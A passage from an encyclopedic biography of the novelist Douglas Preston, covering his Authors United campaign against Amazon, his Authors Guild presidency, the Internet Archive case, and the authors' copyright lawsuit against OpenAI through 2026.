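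Self-published writers had already organised against Preston. Twenty-seven of them, including Hugh Howey and J. A. Konrath, posted a petition in early July called *Stop fighting low prices and fair wages*. It eventually had 8,589 supporters, but readers could sign it as well as authors, so the total isn't comparable with the number of names on Preston's advertisement. The petition argued that New York publishers had long paid authors between 2 and 12.5 per cent of a book's list price, while Amazon paid self-published authors 35 to 70 per cent and let anybody publish. It blamed Hachette for the dispute and accused wealthy authors of defending a system that had served them well. Barry Eisler, another novelist who opposed Preston's campaign, told The Guardian that it was about "preserving publishing for a select few".

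The petition also defended Amazon's tactics, on the grounds that Amazon couldn't promise to deliver books it might soon have no contract to sell and had no reason to stock up on them. Amazon's own message undermines this defence, because in it Amazon said that Hachette had begun to respond only "when we took action to reduce sales of their titles in our store".

The petitioners had a stronger case on royalties. AFP's *Over 900 authors join effort to press Amazon on Hachette* (2014) reported that Amazon wanted to keep 30 per cent of e-book revenue and pass 70 per cent to Hachette, and thought Hachette should give half of its share to the author. The usual e-book royalty was 25 per cent of what the publisher received, or 17.5 per cent of the price under the same split. The Authors Guild also thought the standard royalty was too low, and asked Hachette to reconsider it once the dispute was over.

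### Could the group be neutral?

Howey told Preston that the talks were about e-book prices, so anyone who urged Amazon to back down was in effect fighting for $14.99 e-books. Preston answered that the group had made no statement about prices. This was true of its letters, but its one demand, that Amazon restore normal sales while talks continued, would have helped Hachette by giving it much less reason to compromise. Preston never found a way to speak up for Hachette's authors while remaining completely neutral, a difficulty Writer Beware raised in *Time to Bury the Hachette* (2014).

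Preston's main complaint was that Amazon was deliberately reducing the income of people who had no say in the contract. That complaint didn't depend on neutrality, and Amazon's conduct would be objectionable even if $9.99 were the right price for an e-book. The petitioners asked why there had been so little outrage when Barnes & Noble refused to stock Simon & Schuster's books in an earlier dispute. It was a fair question about the protesters' consistency, but Barnes & Noble was also wrong under the principle in Preston's letter that no bookseller should block the sale of books.

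### The letter to the board

In early September Preston sent the signatories an email, which Publishers Weekly published, estimating that Amazon's "sanctions" had affected 2,500 Hachette authors and more than 7,000 titles. He wrote that the authors' sales at Amazon had fallen by at least half, and in many cases by as much as 90 per cent. By December he put the figures at more than 3,000 authors and 8,000 titles.

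These are a campaigner's figures, but they can be roughly checked against Hachette's reported sales. In November Lagardère reported that Hachette's third-quarter sales had fallen by 18.5 per cent. Authors United later put Amazon's share of new-book sales in the United States at a little over 40 per cent. If Amazon had accounted for the same share of Hachette's sales and then sold half as many of its books, with no buyers going elsewhere, Hachette would have lost about 20 per cent of its sales. An average fall of about half is therefore plausible. A fall of 90 per cent can't have been typical, though some authors may have seen one.

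The group used the same percentages in a letter to Amazon's ten directors, including Bezos, which it planned to send on 17 September. By then it had 1,100 authors, according to the Authors Guild's *AG’s President Stands Up For Writers as Authors United Prepares Second Amazon Letter*. The letter was more personal than the advertisement. In it, the group asked each director, "Do you as an Amazon director approve of this policy of sanctioning books?", and whether they wanted to be associated with the long and ugly history of efforts to block the sale of books. Later that month, Ursula K. Le Guin and clients of the literary agent Andrew Wylie, including Salman Rushdie and Milan Kundera, joined the protest (Poetry Foundation, *'Intolerable'*, 2014).

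### The settlement

Amazon and Hachette announced a multi-year agreement on 13 November. Hachette would set its own e-book prices and get better terms from Amazon when it lowered them, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon, Hachette End Monthslong Dispute*. The companies kept the percentages secret. Amazon lifted its restrictions at once, but Preston said stocks did not return to normal until 26 November. Philip Jones, the editor of *The Bookseller*, called the result a "score-draw" but thought Hachette had come out ahead because it had kept control of prices. *The Bookseller*'s *Relief at conclusion of Amazon/HBG battle* also quoted Preston as saying that the campaign had put pressure on Amazon, which had "started off asking for just outrageous and untenable terms".

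He went further in December, telling Publishers Weekly he was convinced that the letters had played a significant part in the settlement. There is no direct evidence of this, and Simon & Schuster's October agreement with Amazon makes it harder to believe. Like Hachette, Simon & Schuster won the right to set its own e-book prices, with similar incentives to lower them. Howey pointed out in *Amazon and Hachette Come to Terms* that the two announcements were almost identical, and that Simon & Schuster had needed only an offer and a counter-offer to reach its agreement. Hachette had taken most of the year to reach its own, while hundreds of authors campaigned against Amazon.

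In September Preston had said that without the campaign Amazon would already have been targeting Simon & Schuster's books. That is possible, since Amazon had good reason to avoid a second public fight, but Amazon never confirmed it. Amazon and Hachette also had commercial reasons to settle before Christmas. Hachette's sales were falling, and Amazon had just reported disappointing results, although nobody could tell how much the dispute had contributed to them.

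Preston told Publishers Weekly that Amazon could have settled with Hachette the day after it settled with Simon & Schuster, but held out as a warning to others because Pietsch had opposed it so relentlessly "and we did, too". If he is right, the campaign may have prolonged the sanctions it was trying to end. Grandinetti had told him in July that the authors' statements were making Hachette less willing to compromise, though Amazon had an interest in persuading him to stop. The campaign made Amazon's treatment of authors a national story, but it is not known whether it changed the contract.

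### The request for an antitrust inquiry

Preston thought the settlement did not solve the main problem, because Amazon still had the power to do the same thing. The Authors Guild had already sent the Justice Department a paper on Amazon's conduct, and on 1 August 2014 it had hosted a meeting at which authors put their case to government lawyers. Preston then worked with the Guild for almost a year on a new request. Authors United submitted it on 13 July 2015 with the support of the Guild, the American Booksellers Association and the literary agents' association.

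Grogan printed the letter in *Authors, ABA to DOJ*. It called Amazon both a monopoly (a seller that dominates its market) and a monopsony (a buyer so dominant that it can force down what it pays). It stated that Amazon had more than 75 per cent of online sales of physical books, more than 65 per cent of e-book sales and more than 40 per cent of all sales of new books. The authors argued that Amazon left publishers with less money for unknown or risky authors by demanding a larger share of each book's price, and drove other bookshops out of business by selling below cost. They also argued that cheap books couldn't make up for the damage to free expression.

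In *Here’s why the antitrust claim against Amazon by authors groups is doomed*, Ingram (2015) explained that American law allows a company to have a monopoly but not to use it to stifle competition, and that a main test is whether consumers are harmed. Amazon had kept e-book prices low, and there was no clear sign that it had begun to raise them once its rivals were weak. Ingram also thought Amazon had done more for free expression than the big publishers, by letting anyone publish.

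Preston replied in Salon's *Authors United founder says Amazon’s control of the book industry is about* (2015) that John D. Rockefeller had also cut prices, roughly halving the cost of kerosene while destroying hundreds of smaller businesses. He said that Amazon's share of the book market was about the same as the share of the oil market held by Rockefeller's company, Standard Oil, when the government broke it up. Standard Oil still refined almost two-thirds of American oil in 1911, so the comparison holds for e-books but not for books as a whole. Preston also claimed, wrongly, that no corporation had monopolised a vital market for information in the United States before. Western Union dominated the telegraph for decades after the 1866 law that he cited as a safeguard against such a monopoly.

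The Capitol Forum thought the government probably had a good case, but its strongest argument concerned the self-published authors who had defended Amazon. Amazon promoted their e-books more heavily if they agreed to sell them nowhere else for three months. Mark Coker, who ran a competing shop, said thousands of authors had therefore withdrawn their books from Amazon's competitors. Courts had punished this kind of exclusive dealing before. Even so, the Capitol Forum expected action only if the political will to enforce monopoly law grew.

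Justice Department staff met with the group, and in January 2016 Preston wrote that they had taken its concerns seriously but "did not (and cannot)" indicate whether they would investigate, as Publishers Weekly reported. That June The Capitol Forum still couldn't establish whether there was a formal inquiry. The department never announced one or brought a case against Amazon over books. In January 2021, while Preston was the Guild's president, the Open Markets Institute and Authors Guild (2021) reminded the department of the 2015 request and again asked it to act. In August 2023 they and the booksellers made the same appeal to both the department and the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Authors Guild (2023). The commission sued Amazon the following month over its general online marketplace, not its power in the book trade.

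## The Authors Guild presidency and the lawsuit against OpenAI (2019–2026)

Preston was on the Authors Guild's council by 2014, when he organised Authors United, and he became the Guild's president in 2019. Members elected the writer Maya Shanbhag Lang president at the annual meeting on 23 March 2023 (Authors Guild, 2023). The Guild had more than 13,000 members by then. Preston stayed on the council ex officio, as a former president.

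His main public fight as president was with the Internet Archive, a non-profit. After leaving office he joined a much larger case against OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The central issue in both disputes was fair use, the rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's permission.

### The National Emergency Library

The Internet Archive, a digital library in San Francisco, had been scanning printed books and lending the scans online for years. It lent one scan at a time for each printed copy that it or a partner library owned, and the borrower's file stopped working when the loan ended. On 24 March 2020, after the pandemic had closed schools and libraries, the Archive dropped the limit for about 1.4 million books, so that thousands of people could borrow the same scan at once, and called the collection the National Emergency Library.

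Preston compared this to looting a bookshop and handing the books to passers-by. The Archive answered that it was doing a library's job, that readers couldn't reach the printed copies in closed buildings, and that authors could ask it to remove their books. It also said that lending scans was fair use.

The comparison was unfair in one respect, because the Archive had bought its printed copies or received them as gifts. But it did not pay publishers for licences to lend e-books, as ordinary libraries do. Once it dropped the limit, a single second-hand copy could replace thousands of licensed loans.

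Four publishers, including Preston's own, Hachette, sued the Archive over 127 books in June 2020, and the Archive closed the emergency library two weeks early. The publishers also challenged its older practice of lending one scan per printed copy. On 24 March 2023, the day after the Guild elected Lang, Judge John Koeltl ruled for the publishers. An appeal court upheld the result on 4 September 2024. It rejected Koeltl's finding that the lending was commercial, but found that the scans served the same purpose as the publishers' e-books and would compete with them. Since lending one scan per printed copy was unlawful, the less restricted emergency lending was too.

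### Fourteen Days

Preston and Margaret Atwood also edited *Fourteen Days* (2024), a novel set during lockdown in the first weeks of the pandemic. Its proceeds go to the Authors Guild Foundation, the Guild's charitable and educational arm. In the novel, the tenants of a run-down building on Manhattan's Lower East Side gather on the roof every evening and tell each other stories. Thirty-six writers contributed, including Atwood, John Grisham and Scott Turow. Preston wrote the frame narrative, in which the building's superintendent records what the tenants say. The book credits each story to its writer only at the back.

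### A poem from ChatGPT

When Preston first tried ChatGPT, he asked it for an original poem about a character from his books. He recalled in the October 2023 Los Angeles Times article *AI is causing panic for authors. Now the courts are involved* that he got a "terrific poem written in iambic pentameter". He was disturbed by how much information the program had about the character, "way more than it possibly could have gleaned from the internet". He compared the feeling to coming home and finding that somebody had been in the house and taken things. He suspected that OpenAI had used his novels for training.

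Developers train an AI model by adjusting it on large amounts of text so that it can produce text of its own. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) illustrates this with the phrase "drink red wine with". The model gives each possible next word a probability, perhaps 35 per cent for "chicken" and 20 per cent for "beef". Software compares this prediction with the word that came next in the text, then slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers used to calculate its predictions. The software repeats this millions of times with different excerpts. OpenAI says the model doesn't store the excerpts. The model may still learn to reproduce a passage that appears many times in the training text.

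So the poem shows that the model had learned about Preston's character somewhere, but not that it had learned from his novels. OpenAI points out that a model could connect the name Frodo Baggins with a hobbit and a magic ring after processing thousands of reviews, blog posts and short excerpts, without processing Tolkien's books in full. Preston's readers have also written a great deal about his characters. Preston relied on his own estimate of what the model could have learned from the internet, and the newspaper neither named the character nor printed the poem. A detail that appeared in one of his novels and nowhere online would have been much better evidence.

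Preston's claim about where OpenAI got its books was better supported. He told the Los Angeles Times that the company had "almost certainly" used pirate sites such as Library Genesis (LibGen). OpenAI wouldn't discuss this at the time, but in its 2026 brief it said it had used collections of books from LibGen to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but none of the other models in the case. It is still unclear whether those collections included Preston's novels and which model wrote his poem.

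### Seventeen authors sue

On 19 September 2023 Preston, sixteen other authors and the Guild sued OpenAI in the federal court in Manhattan. As named plaintiffs, the authors sued on behalf of themselves and a proposed class of professional fiction writers. Four of them, Preston, Lang, Turow and Roxana Robinson, were current or former Guild presidents.

The Authors Guild's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) covers six works of fiction that Preston wrote alone. It leaves out everything he wrote with Lincoln Child, including the Pendergast series. If his poem was about Pendergast, it concerned books outside his claim.

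The lawyers reported that ChatGPT had accurately summarised *Impact*, *Blasphemy* and *The Codex*, as well as the final chapter of *The Kraken Project*, Preston's novel about an escaped AI. It had also produced detailed outlines for two sequels he never wrote, "Unearthed Secrets" and "The Codex: The Lost Dynasty". They concluded that it couldn't have done any of this without training on the books.

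That goes too far, because a model needs only a plot summary and the characters' names to invent a sequel, and reviewers had already described much of what happens in *The Kraken Project*. The summary of the last chapter is better evidence, since reviewers usually avoid giving away endings, but the lawyers didn't include its text.

They had a stronger argument about OpenAI's data in general. OpenAI had told the US patent office in 2019 that it trained on collections that included copyrighted works, and that analysing such collections meant copying them first. It had also named two sets of books it used to train GPT-3, "Books1" and "Books2", without saying where the second came from. The lawyers worked out from the size of Books2, 55 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that it held more than 100,000 books. Few places apart from pirate sites offered that many e-books in bulk.

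The authors asked for damages for lost licence fees and sales, and for an order to stop the copying. According to the Authors Guild, the median full-time author earned just over $20,000 a year from writing. Much of that came from jobs such as writing for websites, which clients were starting to give to ChatGPT. Preston objected that OpenAI hadn't asked permission and wasn't paying, and he called the result "basically theft of our creative work on a grand scale".

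### A clearing house for books

Preston proposed a central clearing house that would license books to AI developers, giving authors a new source of income and the companies good training data. "We're not opposed at all to AI," he told the Los Angeles Times. He said the Guild had tried to arrange something like this with OpenAI, but the two sides couldn't agree. OpenAI declined to discuss the talks.

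No developer can negotiate separately with hundreds of thousands of authors, and few authors could afford to negotiate with OpenAI. A clearing house would solve this problem by selling the permissions together and dividing the money, as similar bodies already do for songs and photocopies. It would still have to decide how to share the fees between bestsellers and books that sold few copies.

Preston's plan would also have to let authors refuse. Michael Connelly, a crime novelist and fellow plaintiff, told the newspaper that he would probably have said no even for money. He had already stipulated in his will that no other author may continue his Harry Bosch series, and he certainly didn't want a machine to do it. The plan would suit authors who mainly want payment, but it would help Connelly only if he could keep his books out and the companies respected his refusal.

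Preston's comments in that interview were about permission and payment. He didn't raise the kind of danger he had imagined in *The Kraken Project*.

### What fair use has to settle

OpenAI's main defence is that training is fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. They are more likely to accept copying that has a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative. OpenAI says it copied books to find statistical patterns in language, whereas the authors wrote them for people to read.

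The Guild had already lost an important case on this point in 2015, when an appeal court allowed Google to scan millions of books without permission so that people could search them and see short extracts. The Internet Archive lost its case because it gave readers whole books. OpenAI relies on that difference and argues that ChatGPT is more like Google's search tool. The authors can reply that ChatGPT, unlike that tool, can write novels.

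In June 2025, before OpenAI filed its brief, two judges in California ruled on training with copyrighted books. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training of its Claude models was fair use, but that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm, but he thought that in many cases training could damage the market for books so badly that it would be unlawful. The New York court doesn't have to follow either ruling.

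### The rulings of October 2025

By then the plaintiffs in the Guild's case had added Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, as a defendant, and in April 2025 the federal courts combined about a dozen suits against OpenAI for pretrial proceedings, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reported. Judge Sidney Stein, who had handled the Guild's suit from the start, took charge of them all and issued two rulings on 27 October.

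In one, he refused to dismiss the claim that ChatGPT's answers themselves infringe the authors' copyrights. He looked at what ChatGPT had written about novels by George R. R. Martin, author of *A Game of Thrones*. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Class Action Lawsuit Against OpenAI Moves Forward* quotes him as finding that a detailed summary conveyed "the overall tone and feel of the original work". He thought a reader could also find outlines for possible sequels substantially similar to the originals. The lawyers had obtained the same kinds of summaries and sequel outlines for Preston's novels, so the decision was encouraging for claims like his.

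Stein distinguished novels from news. In an earlier decision in *The New York Times*'s suit, he had found that ChatGPT's summaries merely repeated facts, which nobody can own. Copyright can protect a novelist's plot, setting and characters. But he decided only that a jury could find infringement. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) noted that he took no position on fair use.

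Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, also refused to throw out the claim that OpenAI had infringed copyright simply by downloading the books. OpenAI had argued that this claim was new because the earlier complaints had linked the downloads to training, but Stein found that those complaints already contained the necessary facts. The authors could therefore lose on training and still recover money for piracy, as the authors who sued Anthropic did. Stein also limited the case to seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o Mini, and struck out the allegations about GPT-5.

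### Both sides ask for judgment

On 4 September 2026 the authors and OpenAI each asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling a judge can give without a trial when there is no real dispute about the facts that matter. For the purposes of its motion, OpenAI accepted that it had used at least one of the plaintiffs' books to train some of its models. It asked Stein to rule that this was fair use.

OpenAI's best evidence is that ChatGPT rarely repeats text from the plaintiffs' books. OpenAI's expert searched 95 million answers from 20 million real conversations and found only 14 that did. Twelve of the repeated passages were 32 words or shorter, and the longest was 122 words. The authors' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts to try to make the models continue passages from the books. The longest run of copied text was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62 per cent of the novel, so people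 are unlikely to use ChatGPT as a free copy of the book.

The authors make a different argument about the market, saying that OpenAI used their work to build a machine that can produce competing books in minutes and that such books are already flooding the shops. In its announcement of the motion, the Authors Guild (2026) quoted Tarun Gogineni, OpenAI's head of model writing quality, as describing a "research mission" to have GPT models write the last two books of Martin's series. Preston had said in 2023 that Martin joined the lawsuit because fans were using ChatGPT to write those books.

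OpenAI replies that copyright has never protected authors from competition by new books that don't copy theirs. It adds that the plaintiffs are still selling well and can't identify particular sales they have lost. That point is difficult for the plaintiffs partly because they are so successful, though their fame also brings the case attention. A flood of cheap books would probably hurt little-known writers long before it hurt Grisham or Martin. Preston had made a similar argument about Amazon's tactics in 2014, which he said did most harm to first-time authors.

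OpenAI's defense of the downloads is weaker. The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) says that an OpenAI employee began downloading books from LibGen in October 2018. It also says that the company called two of its collections "Libgen1" and "Libgen 2" internally, but renamed them "Books1" and "Books2" in its paper on GPT-3. If so, the lawyers' guess about Books2 in 2023 was correct. OpenAI argues that the downloading was the first step in a transformative use. But it could have bought copies of most of these books, so the new purpose doesn't explain why it took them from a pirate site.

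The two sides also disagree about licences, the remedy Preston favoured. OpenAI says copyright law does not recognise the loss of a training fee as a harm. This argument has some logic, because authors are owed a fee only if OpenAI needed their permission, and the court has to decide whether it did. The authors rely on a 1994 ruling against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. The appeal court counted lost fees as a harm, partly because Texaco could have paid through an existing clearing house. A working market for training licences would therefore strengthen the authors' legal case as well as provide them with income.

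Opposing briefs were due in early October and final replies in early November. If Stein finds that important facts are in dispute, the case will go to trial.

Preston is no longer listed as a named plaintiff. He still appeared in a case heading from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York after Microsoft became a defendant, but he is not among the thirteen authors the Authors Guild named in September 2026. Only seven of the original seventeen plaintiffs remain, and all four Guild presidents are missing. The plaintiffs now want to represent authors whose books OpenAI or Microsoft downloaded or otherwise reproduced. If the court approves such a class and OpenAI copied Preston's novels, he could share in any award without suing in his own name.
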